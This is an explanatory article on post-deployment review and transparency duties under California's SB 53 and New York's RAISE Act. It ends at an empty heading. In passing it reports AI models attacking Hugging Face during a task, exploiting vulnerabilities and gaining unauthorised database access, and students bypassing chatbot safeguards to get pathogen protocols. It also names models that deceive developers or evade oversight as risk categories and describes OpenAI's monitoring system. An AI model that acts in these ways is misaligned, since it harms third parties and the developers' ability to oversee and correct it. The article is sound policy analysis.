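# Post-deployment review duties under California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

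## What are SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and whom do they bind?

California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act (the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) are state laws that regulate the companies developing the largest general-purpose AI models. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. Both require the biggest developers to publish their methods for assessing and controlling catastrophic risk, publish a report with each new model, and send the state confidential summaries about the risks of models they use in-house. Both also require developers to report certain serious incidents. Neither law sets a level of safety that a model must reach before release.

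Most of the two texts match almost word for word, because New York took California's law as the base for its own.

### From the veto of SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. According to the bill analysis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), developers would have needed a way to shut a dangerous model down completely, an outside auditor, and a set of safety protocols before training began. The bill would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk and created a state Board of Frontier Models to oversee these rules.

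Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive systems "could give the public a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous (Newsom 2024, *SB 1047 Veto Message*). He also faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science".

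Newsom then commissioned a group of academics to work out what such a law might look like. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models (2025) published its report on 17 June 2025 and described its approach as "trust but verify". It favoured openness about developers' own risk assessments, a system for reporting harmful events, and coverage thresholds that the state could revise as the technology changed.

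Wiener also wrote SB 53, which turned part of that advice into law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor", and legislators narrowed it further before passing it. They dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also replaced public disclosure of in-house risk assessments with confidential summaries. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country.

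SB 53 still selects models by computing power, a method Newsom had criticised. In the act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature conceded that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The act also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the definitions need changing, but only the legislature can change them. A crude threshold probably does less damage in SB 53 than it would have done in SB 1047, because crossing it now brings duties to publish and report instead of a possible ban on release.

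### The RAISE Act as passed and as rewritten

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act on 12 June 2025, five days before the California group reported. That version was closer to SB 1047. It required developers to "hold back unreasonably risky models", according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *The RAISE Act*. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, developers also had to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and to consider changes in their models' capabilities when they reviewed their safety protocols each year.

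The bill reached Governor Kathy Hochul only in December. In her approval message, quoted in the New York Law Journal (2025), she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that she opened negotiations by proposing SB 53 almost verbatim, and that legislators then negotiated some stronger terms back in. She signed the act on 19 December 2025 as part of a deal, described in Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), for the legislature to amend it in its January session to bring it closer to California's.

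The amending bill, S 8828, repealed the whole article and replaced it with a new one, as the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shows. The Senate passed it by 58 votes to 1 on 28 January 2026 and the Assembly passed it on 11 March, according to the timeline in PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March. The original act was due to take effect on 19 March, so it was nominally in effect for about a week before its replacement moved the start to 1 January 2027.

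Many published descriptions of the RAISE Act date from 2025 and include duties that no longer exist. The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models is gone. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts are gone too.

### Which models and which companies

The two laws share their core definitions. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a broad data set, designed for general use and adaptable to many different tasks. It becomes a frontier model once its training has taken more than 10^26 operations, or individual computer calculations. The count includes the original training run and any later training or other material modification by the developer. It excludes computing used to answer users' requests, which is not training.

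Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold of 10^26. It then uses another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards good outputs. The total is now 1.1 × 10^26, so the company has a frontier model. The model crossed the threshold two thirds of the way through the second stage. If the company had planned both stages from the start, it would have been bound as soon as training began, because a frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun to train one and intends to use that much computing power.

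The count is less clear when two companies share the work. If one firm releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second firm adds another 3 × 10^25, the finished model may well exceed the 10^26 threshold. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and each firm has used less than 10^26. On the plain wording, neither seems to be a frontier developer. Most businesses don't face this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the definition excludes companies that only use, host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them.

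A frontier developer's duties depend on its revenue. It counts as large if its gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a laboratory with few sales of its own counts as large if its parent company's revenue is high enough. The revenue does not have to come from AI. A company that first passes $500 million in 2026 takes on the full set of duties in 2027. A smaller frontier developer must only provide a short factual report on each model, report incidents, be truthful about catastrophic risk, and meet some duties towards its employees in California.

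Several duties start when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Supplying the model to a few paying customers counts as deployment, even without a public release. Giving it to an outside firm mainly so that the firm can help develop or test it does not count, nor does use by the developer's own staff, however extensive.

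The RAISE Act has two limits that SB 53 lacks. It applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York State. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, as well as Empire AI, a research computing consortium.

### What counts as catastrophic risk

Nearly every duty in the two laws depends on the phrase "catastrophic risk". Both statutes define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Developing, storing, using and deploying the model all count as work with it. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

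- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Ten thousand separate frauds costing $200,000 each would total $2 billion but fall outside the definition unless they formed one incident. A cyberattack that a human hacker closely directs, using a model as an assistant, does not fit the second item because a person is supervising. The definition also excludes harms such as discrimination or election disinformation, unless they lead to deaths, injuries or losses on this scale through one of the listed routes.

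Both laws list three exclusions. The first covers information that a model outputs if substantially similar information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook or a website in its defence, but not a competitor's chatbot. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software, if the model itself did not materially contribute to the harm. Under a separate section, a fall in the value of shares is not property damage, so it does not count towards the $1 billion.

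The first exclusion follows the working group's advice to look at marginal risk, the danger a model adds beyond what older tools such as search engines already allow. In an example from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a search engine can lead someone to information about the deadliest pathogens, while a frontier model could compile that information and guide the person through making one.

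### Why both laws rest on disclosure

These laws require a large frontier developer to write its own safety standard, which a regulator would usually do. The developer must publish this standard as a frontier AI framework, a document setting out how it tests for dangerous capabilities, what thresholds and safeguards it uses, and how it responds to incidents. The developer decides what the framework says on each of these required topics, but faces a civil penalty if it doesn't comply with what it has published.

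The case for this design starts from a lack of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen writers led by Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in poor rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the missing evidence. Developers hold most of the expertise, so they design the precautions and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies then check their claims. Cuéllar, one of the thirteen, co-led the California working group, so this is partly the designers' own account. The working group had drawn a similar lesson from the tobacco industry, whose companies had hidden what they knew about smoking and cancer.

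Holding companies to their own promises has a weakness, because it gives them a reason to promise little and to word it vaguely. New York's legislators seem to have had this problem in mind. California requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's text requires one that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" it. How much more specific this makes the frameworks will depend on enforcement, since neither law defines "detail".

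The acts also provide for less verification than the slogan "trust but verify" suggests. With the audit requirements removed, the states rely on published documents, confidential summaries, incident reports and, in California, protected disclosures by employees. Neither act forbids releasing a model simply because it is dangerous. A developer that honestly assessed a grave risk, reported it and followed its own framework could release the model without breaching either act, though other laws might still apply.

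### Safety claims, and how later evidence undermines them

A safety claim is a statement, supported by evidence, that a model's risk stays within some limit. For example, a developer might claim that its new model cannot give a novice expert-level help towards a biological weapon. Researchers call the full argument, from the tests to the conclusion, a safety case. Under both laws, such claims belong in the transparency report, where a large frontier developer must summarise its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it deploys a model.

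The claim about the biological weapon would assume that the testers drew out the model's full capabilities, that the safeguards against dangerous requests hold against people who work hard to get round them, and that the model behaves in ordinary use as it did under test. The last assumption fails if the model is misaligned (it tends to pursue aims or use means that its developer did not intend) and hides this from the testers.

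All of these assumptions are more likely to fail after release, because far more people then try far more things. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cites a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialised training used various chatbots to look for pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. Within an hour, they had bypassed the safeguards and identified four candidates, and the chatbots had supplied protocols for making them. The exercise shows that those safeguards were unreliable, but it is weaker evidence on catastrophic risk as the statutes define it. The committee mentions no comparison group using ordinary search, and without one it is hard to tell how much the chatbots added to what was already public.

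Ziosi reports that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to external databases, turning once-hypothetical risks into "serious, documented concerns". A developer whose report said a model could not do these things, or was safely contained, would have reason to recheck that claim.

New evidence does not show that the developer lied, since its tests may have been careful and its conclusion reasonable at the time. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The problem is that the transparency report is due by the day of release, when the developer knows least about how the model behaves when other people use it.

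### The duties in both states

California's publication duties are in section 22757.12 of its Business and Professions Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 22757.12* (2025), and its incident rules are in the next section. New York's duties and rules are in sections 1421, 1422 and 1428 of its General Business Law. Reports to the state go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) in California and to DIGIT, an office within the Department of Financial Services, in New York. DIGIT may add reporting or publication requirements by regulation. In the table below, a critical safety incident is any of four kinds of event, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns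 allow and keep the full text for five years.

| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When | Does the public see it? | Difference between the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Standing duty; review at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Yes, with redactions | New York requires the description to be "in detail" |
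| Transparency report: basic facts such as release date, intended uses and restrictions | All frontier developers | The public | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | Yes, with redactions | None |
| Transparency report: summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public | Same as above | Yes, with redactions | None |
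| Internal-use summary of catastrophic risk assessments | Large frontier developers | Cal OES; DIGIT | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | No | California: the developer sets the other schedule and notifies Cal OES. New York: DIGIT must agree to it |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Cal OES; DIGIT | California: within 15 days of discovery. New York: within 72 hours of determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred | Not the report itself; each state produces anonymised annual totals | Deadline; annual totals start in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York |
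| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | No duty to publish | None |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers; large ones also for statements about following their framework | Everyone | At all times | Not applicable | None |
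| Notify covered employees (those responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents) of their right to disclose, and do not retaliate | All frontier developers; large ones must also run an anonymous internal channel | Covered employees | Standing duty; notice on permanent display or in writing each year | No | California only |
| File a disclosure statement on ownership and contacts, and pay a share of DIGIT's costs | Large frontier developers | DIGIT | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York; renew every two years, or sooner after a material change or a transfer of the model | DIGIT publishes a list of those that have filed | New York only |

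## When must a developer review and change its published safety framework?

In both California and New York, a large frontier developer must review its frontier AI framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. These duties apply to the framework document. They do not require the developer to retest or otherwise reassess a released model unless its own framework promises to do so.

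### The ten matters a framework must cover

Section 22757.12(a) of California's Business and Professions Code, reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires a large frontier developer to write, implement, comply with and publish a framework for its frontier models. Implementing and complying are separate duties. A developer implements its framework by setting up the tests, staff and approvals it describes, and complies by following the framework in each case. If a company hired a team to test whether each model could help someone make biological weapons, as its framework required, but let one model skip the tests to meet a launch date, it would have implemented the framework but failed to comply with it.

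The developer must describe how it approaches ten matters. Most concern decisions before release, but several can also affect a model already in use.

| Item | What the developer must describe | What it can mean for a released model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How it builds national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework | A new standard may be a reason to update the framework |
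| 2 | The thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it assesses them | The developer repeats the assessment only if it has committed to do so |
| 3 | The mitigations (safeguards) it applies in response to those assessments | New safeguards follow from new assessments, so they depend on item 2 |
| 4 | How it reviews assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house | The review belongs to that decision, and any later one is optional |
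| 5 | How it uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards | Outside testing may continue after release if the developer provides for it |
| 6 | How it revisits and updates the framework, any criteria that trigger an update, and how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report | This is the natural place for a list of triggers |
| 7 | How it secures unreleased model weights, the trained numerical values that make up a model | Probably still relevant where customers use a model online and the weights stay private |
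| 8 | How it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents | Applies before and after release |
| 9 | The internal governance that makes sure these processes happen | The developer can name who must act on new evidence |
| 10 | How it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including models that circumvent oversight | Applies to in-house use, whether or not customers also have the model |

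The statute sets the topics but lets the developer decide how to address them. Item 6 covers "any criteria that trigger updates", and "any" seems to allow a developer to have none beyond the annual review. Those criteria also concern updates to the framework, so a developer could list them all without saying when it will retest a model.

This list only partly covers evidence of misalignment. The thresholds in item 2 concern what a model is able to do, while misalignment concerns what it tends to do. A model could turn out to deceive its overseers without being more capable than its developer thought, and so stay below every capability threshold in the framework. Item 10 mentions models that circumvent oversight, but only in connection with the developer's own use. Item 8 covers some deception by released models, because one kind of critical safety incident involves a model deceiving its developer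 to get around controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

A developer can fill this gap by writing a threshold for misaligned behaviour. It has some reason to do so, since the definition of catastrophic risk includes harm from a model that evades control. But no item expressly requires such a threshold for released models.

### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same ten matters in the same order, lettered (a) to (j), and repeats the annual review and the 30-day rule almost word for word. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' framework requirements identical. The topics are identical, but the article does not mention that New York requires detail.

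The difference could matter most for item 6. A developer might write that it will update its framework "when circumstances warrant". In California it could argue that this describes its approach, however thinly, but in New York it would struggle to call it a detailed description of how it handles updates. A company that publishes one framework for both states would be safest following New York's wording.

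New York's regulator, DIGIT, can also add requirements, including that developers send it their frameworks, which the act itself does not require. The level of detail is still undecided in California too, and Ziosi lists it among the choices the state has to make as it implements SB 53.

### The annual review

Under subdivision (b)(1), the developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". The framework is a single document covering all the developer's frontier models. Results for a particular model belong in that model's transparency report, which the developer does not have to review annually.

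A developer might release a model in February 2027 and review its framework in November. During the review, it might decide that its test for biological risk has become too easy to pass and replace it with a harder one for future models. The developer would have met the annual duty even if it never ran the harder test on the February model, which might well fail it.

The original RAISE Act tied the annual review to changes in models' capabilities. The 2026 amendment replaced that provision with California's wording, so it is hard to argue that the current text implies the same duty.

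Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* similarly finds that SB 53 does not require continuous validation (checking repeatedly that a system still works as claimed) or monitoring for drift (a change in a system's behaviour over time). The analysis scores the act against principles that the legislature never adopted, so its low marks reflect a view of what the law ought to contain. However, the statute does lack these two duties.

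The law also doesn't specify what evidence the developer must consider in the review or who must conduct it. A developer that reviews its framework and decides not to change it doesn't have to publish anything, so outsiders can't tell whether it conducted a careful review or none.

The duty could be difficult to enforce for the same reason. New York's list of violations that carry a civil penalty includes failing to publish a compliant document and failing to follow one's own framework, but it does not mention skipping a review. The attorney general would probably have to show that the developer broke a promise in its framework to conduct an annual review, or argue that a framework no longer complies if the developer skips its annual review.

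Neither statute specifies how to count the year for the annual review. OpenAI published its SB 53 framework on 28 May 2026. Its first review is due by 28 May 2027 if the year runs from publication, or by 31 December 2026 if "once per year" means once in each calendar year. A developer can satisfy both readings by reviewing by the earlier date. In New York the duty begins on 1 January 2027, and one review can serve both states if the developer uses the same framework in each.

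### Publishing a material change

A developer can change its framework at any time without getting the state's permission or announcing the change in advance. If the change is material, the developer must publish the modified framework and a justification for the change within 30 days under subdivision (b)(2).

Neither law defines "material". Deleting a capability threshold is clearly a material change, and correcting a web address clearly is not. Small changes of wording can be harder to classify. For example, replacing "we will retest" with "we may retest" turns a commitment into an option, so a developer would be unwise to treat the edit as merely stylistic.

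The 30 days appear to run from the day the developer modifies its framework. A company could therefore adopt a weaker framework on 1 March, release a model under it on 10 March, and publish the new text on 30 March without missing the publication deadline. It is less clear whether the company would have complied with its framework on 10 March, when the public could see only the old version. The company could argue that a 30-day period makes sense only if changes take effect before publication. The state could answer that the law requires developers to follow the framework they publish, so the old version bound the company until the new one appeared. The wording supports both readings. A developer can avoid the dispute by publishing a change on the day it takes effect.

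The law sets no standard for the justification. A developer might explain that research has shown a test to be unreliable, or that a competitor has released a similar model with fewer safeguards. Either would be a justification in the ordinary sense, and no official has to find it persuasive. The developer may also redact parts of the published document on the usual grounds, such as trade secrets. But the modified framework must still cover all ten topics, and the developer may not lie about its reasons where they concern its management of catastrophic risk.

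### When a promise to reassess becomes binding

If a developer's framework commits it to reassessing released models, the law requires it to do so. Exactly what that involves depends on the framework's wording. For example, if outside researchers find a reliable way past the safeguards of a model already on sale, developers with differently worded frameworks may have different duties.

The first developer wrote in its framework, "We will repeat our risk assessment of a deployed model within 60 days of learning that its safeguards have failed." It must now do the assessment, and missing the deadline would breach both the framework and the law. The second wrote, "We may reassess deployed models where appropriate." This leaves the decision to the developer, so a prosecutor would find little to enforce. The third described only how it tests models before release, so it has no duty under its framework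 to reassess the model. Other duties may still apply, for example if the failure leads to a critical safety incident.

If the first developer's promise covers only failed safeguards, evidence of misalignment, such as a finding that the model deceives its users, would likewise not start the 60 days. A promise to reassess after "any evidence that materially undermines our published conclusions" would cover both failed safeguards and misalignment, but it would lead to arguments over what is material.

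To know what a company must do, one therefore has to establish which document is its framework under SB 53, whether that document contains a commitment about models already released, and what event starts the time limit for acting on it. This has to be done separately for each company, including Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, because a trigger in one company's framework creates no duty for another.

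### Which document does the law bind?

Several large developers had published voluntary safety policies before SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic each responded to it with another document.

Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), posted on 19 December, presents the company's Frontier Compliance Framework as its response to the new law. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish such a plan. The framework covers how Anthropic evaluates the risks of cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control of an AI system, along with its safeguards and incident response. Evidence that a Claude model was evading oversight would therefore be relevant to a risk that Anthropic has undertaken to assess. Whether Anthropic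 then had to reassess a released model would depend on a specific commitment to do so, because listing a risk in the framework does not set a date for assessing it again.

OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its frontier AI framework under California's act. The document also serves as a public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI designed it to meet "baseline legal requirements". CIO Dive lists offensive cyber capabilities, risk management and incident response among the framework's subjects.

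The company's older and better-known policy is the Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, which sets capability thresholds and the safeguards required at each. When it announced the new document, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. OpenAI is legally bound by the commitments that appear in both documents, but it can argue that SB 53 does not bind it to those that appear only in the Preparedness Framework.

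The argument is good but not certain to succeed. New York's act defines a frontier AI framework as documented technical and organisational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a voluntary policy such as the Preparedness Framework seems to fit that definition. A state attorney general might argue that a company cannot escape a published safety protocol by calling another document its official framework. But both acts require "a" framework, in the singular, and a developer that has published one covering all ten topics has done what the text requires. A developer could also bring its voluntary policy within the law by referring to it in the official framework as a procedure it will follow.

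A company can have ordinary reasons for keeping two documents, since statutory definitions of risk may not match its own and a legal filing has to satisfy regulators in several places. But the arrangement also lets the company put its most demanding promises in the document it can change without answering to the state.

### What changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and rebuilt the policy around two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. According to Semafor, the purpose was to avoid a slowdown in development.

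Dropping the pledge was a major change for anyone who had relied on it. Its effect under SB 53 depends on whether the pledge was part of the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic had published for the act two months earlier. If it was, either directly or by reference, dropping it was surely a material modification, and Anthropic had until 26 March to publish the revised framework and its reasons for the change. If the pledge appeared only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, the 30-day rule did not apply.

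OpenAI's revision followed two events. In July one of its models attacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, while trying to complete a task. In August OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. OpenAI described both events in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August.

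OpenAI was by then rewriting the Preparedness Framework. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports the company's explanation that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in a document that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI said the new measures, which included closer monitoring throughout development and earlier work on alignment and security, were not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack.

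In OpenAI's new monitoring system, classifiers (programs that sort activity into categories) flag suspicious behaviour and pass it to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. OpenAI also added controls during training to discourage deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. The monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

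In this case, evidence of misaligned behaviour helped change OpenAI's safety practice. But most of the changes concerned how OpenAI trains and tests new models, and a customer using an older model could not tell from them whether OpenAI had reconsidered that model's risk.

OpenAI's assessment of Astra is one example of a reassessment. OpenAI first found that the model might be at the Critical level. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, that the model had reached that level. By OpenAI's account, a suitably equipped Astra could discover new vulnerabilities in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them, largely by itself. OpenAI completed this reassessment before the public release. The statute leaves developers to decide whether to apply the same process to a released model.

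OpenAI changed its practices before it finished updating its Frontier Governance Framework. SB 53 allows this, because a developer that does more than its framework requires still complies with it. But the 30-day rule applies only when a developer modifies its framework, so if OpenAI never added the 30-minute alert to the framework, it could later drop the alert without publishing a justification.

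OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a blog post of 18 November, describes further measures: safety cases, stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to outside customers. OpenAI also monitors its frontier models in most settings where customers use them, which could produce evidence that would justify reviewing a released model again. The post describes OpenAI's current practice and is not a framework under SB 53.

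OpenAI's *Safety* page lists an updated specification of how its models should behave and an addendum to a system card among its posts from 7 October to 9 November 2026, but no new Preparedness Framework, so the rewritten version had apparently not been published by then. When it is, the 30-day rule will matter only if the rewrite also changes the Frontier Governance Framework. That seems likely where the two frameworks overlap, since OpenAI could hardly follow one set of thresholds in practice and publish another for California.

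### Can a developer simply lower its own standard?

Critics can fairly object that a rule is weak if the company bound by it can rewrite it. For example, the developer discussed earlier, which promised to reassess a model within 60 days of a safeguard failure, might learn of a failure on 1 June and have until 31 July to finish the assessment. It could delete the promise from its framework on 15 June and publish the new version on 10 July, three weeks before the assessment is due, with a short explanation that such assessments take staff away from more important work.

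The state might argue that the duty arose on 1 June and still applied after the edit. That would be the fairer result, but neither act has a rule for commitments already triggered when a developer amends its framework. A developer could settle the matter by stating that changes apply only to later events, but one that wants to avoid the duty has an incentive to leave this vague.

The usual reply is that a company that weakens its framework has to do so publicly. Wu (2025), in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*, quotes Anthropic's view that under the law a company's transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". The 30-day rule gives journalists, customers, employees and legislators the new text and a stated reason, which they can compare with what the company does next. Without it, a developer could replace a web page and hope that nobody had kept a copy. A developer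 that weakens its safeguards just after a bad test result will have to give a public reason for the change.

Flexibility is also useful because researchers keep finding that tests are too easy or that a threshold measures the wrong thing, and a company should be able to correct its framework without waiting for an official's approval. If every revision needed approval, developers would probably promise less at the start. OpenAI's 2026 rewrite made its framework stricter in at least some respects, and the same 30-day rule applies whether a revision tightens or loosens a framework.

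Publicity can hold a developer to its framework only if people can tell whether the developer is following the current version. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argues that they often cannot, because SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance and enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. ARI opposed making SB 53 the national standard, so it had reason to stress the act's faults, but the act provides for no routine inspections that would answer this criticism. A developer that openly weakens its framework may attract more criticism than one that keeps an impressive framework and ignores it.

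The reply also applies only to the document the law covers. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause pledge became public because the company publishes its voluntary policy and reporters read it. The 30-day rule doesn't require a developer to publish a new text or give a reason when it changes a promise that exists only in such a policy. Developers can therefore keep their options open by writing a modest framework for the state and making stronger promises elsewhere. New York's demand for detail makes a modest framework harder to write, and DIGIT could narrow the gap further by setting out how specifically a developer must describe what would lead it to review a released model again.

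## When does a changed model need a new transparency report?

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Neither California nor New York defines that phrase, but large developers must explain in their frameworks how they apply it. New evidence about an unchanged model does not by itself require a report in either state.

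### What the report must contain

Under section 22757.12(c), as Counsel Stack reproduces it, every frontier developer must publish seven basic items: its website address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, forms of output (such as text or images), intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use. A developer could list all of these without running any safety tests. The contact details may help a researcher who has found a dangerous fault, but the law doesn't require the developer to answer.

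A large frontier developer must also summarise:

- the assessments of catastrophic risk that it conducted on the model under its framework;
- the results of those assessments;
- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved;
- any other steps it took to meet the framework's requirements for that model.

A developer needs to summarise only the assessments conducted under its framework. If the framework doesn't call for tests of whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, the developer can leave such tests out of the report even if its researchers have run them. A developer that used no outside evaluators can state that. The law sets no minimum length for the summaries.

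The summary of other steps should help readers compare what a developer promised with what it did for a particular model, although they may disagree about what it promised. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex to clarify wording in its Preparedness Framework that it considered ambiguous. A watchdog group claimed that the company violated SB 53 with that model, which OpenAI disputes.

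Developers must publish the report before or when they make the model available to customers. They get no grace period like the 30 days allowed for publishing a changed framework. Before SB 53, companies decided when to publish. Fortune (2025) reports that British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro and asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Both states set an earlier deadline, because supplying a model to a few paying customers already counts as deployment.

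With each release, most large developers already publish a system card or model card that describes the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. A developer that includes the required information in this card complies with the law without a separate report. But a system card usually covers much more than the law requires, including scores on coding or general knowledge tests, so only part of it serves as the statutory report.

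Morrison Foerster describes the two states' transparency reports as identical, which is true of their required contents. California's law also encourages, but does not require, developers to disclose more than the minimum, in line with industry best practice or better. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* omits that provision, but because the extra disclosure is optional, a single system card can satisfy both laws.

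### What a developer may leave out

A developer may redact the report on the usual grounds, such as public safety, or to comply with another federal or state law. For example, a summary of biological risk might omit the name of a pathogen and the laboratory step where the model gave useful help. The published version would then have to describe what kind of information is missing and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. A statement such as "We have removed details of two experiments because they could help someone make a weapon" would probably be enough.

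Neither act specifies when the five-year period for keeping unredacted information begins, though the date of publication is the natural starting point. The acts also don't require an official to approve redactions in advance, so the retained text is most useful in a later investigation, when the state might check whether a company hid a trade secret or an embarrassing result.

The law requires summaries of the risk assessments, so a developer can often avoid the redaction rules by leaving a detail out of the summary. It then has no duty to describe the omission or keep a fuller version, but the summary must not be materially misleading about catastrophic risk.

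### Who decides what is substantial?

Under item 6 of the required framework contents, large developers must describe how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Developers therefore make the initial decision, but it is less clear whether that decision is final. If a framework counted only a change of the model's name as substantial, a state attorney general could argue that the duty to publish is separate from the duty to describe a method, and that "substantially modified" keeps its ordinary meaning. The developer could reply that the legislature deliberately left the decision to developers. The state's argument seems stronger in such an extreme case, but a court might well defer to a developer that had followed a reasonable method.

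Smaller frontier developers have no framework in which to set out a method, so they must rely on the ordinary meaning of "substantially modified". The question matters less for them because their report contains only the seven basic facts.

An older California law uses a similar phrase, "substantial modification." According to the bill digest published by CalMatters, developers must post documentation about their training data before making a generative AI system or service, or a substantial modification to one, available to Californians. A court might look to that law for guidance, but it covers systems and services, while SB 53 covers models, and a company can change a service a great deal without changing the model inside it.

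#### OpenAI's approach

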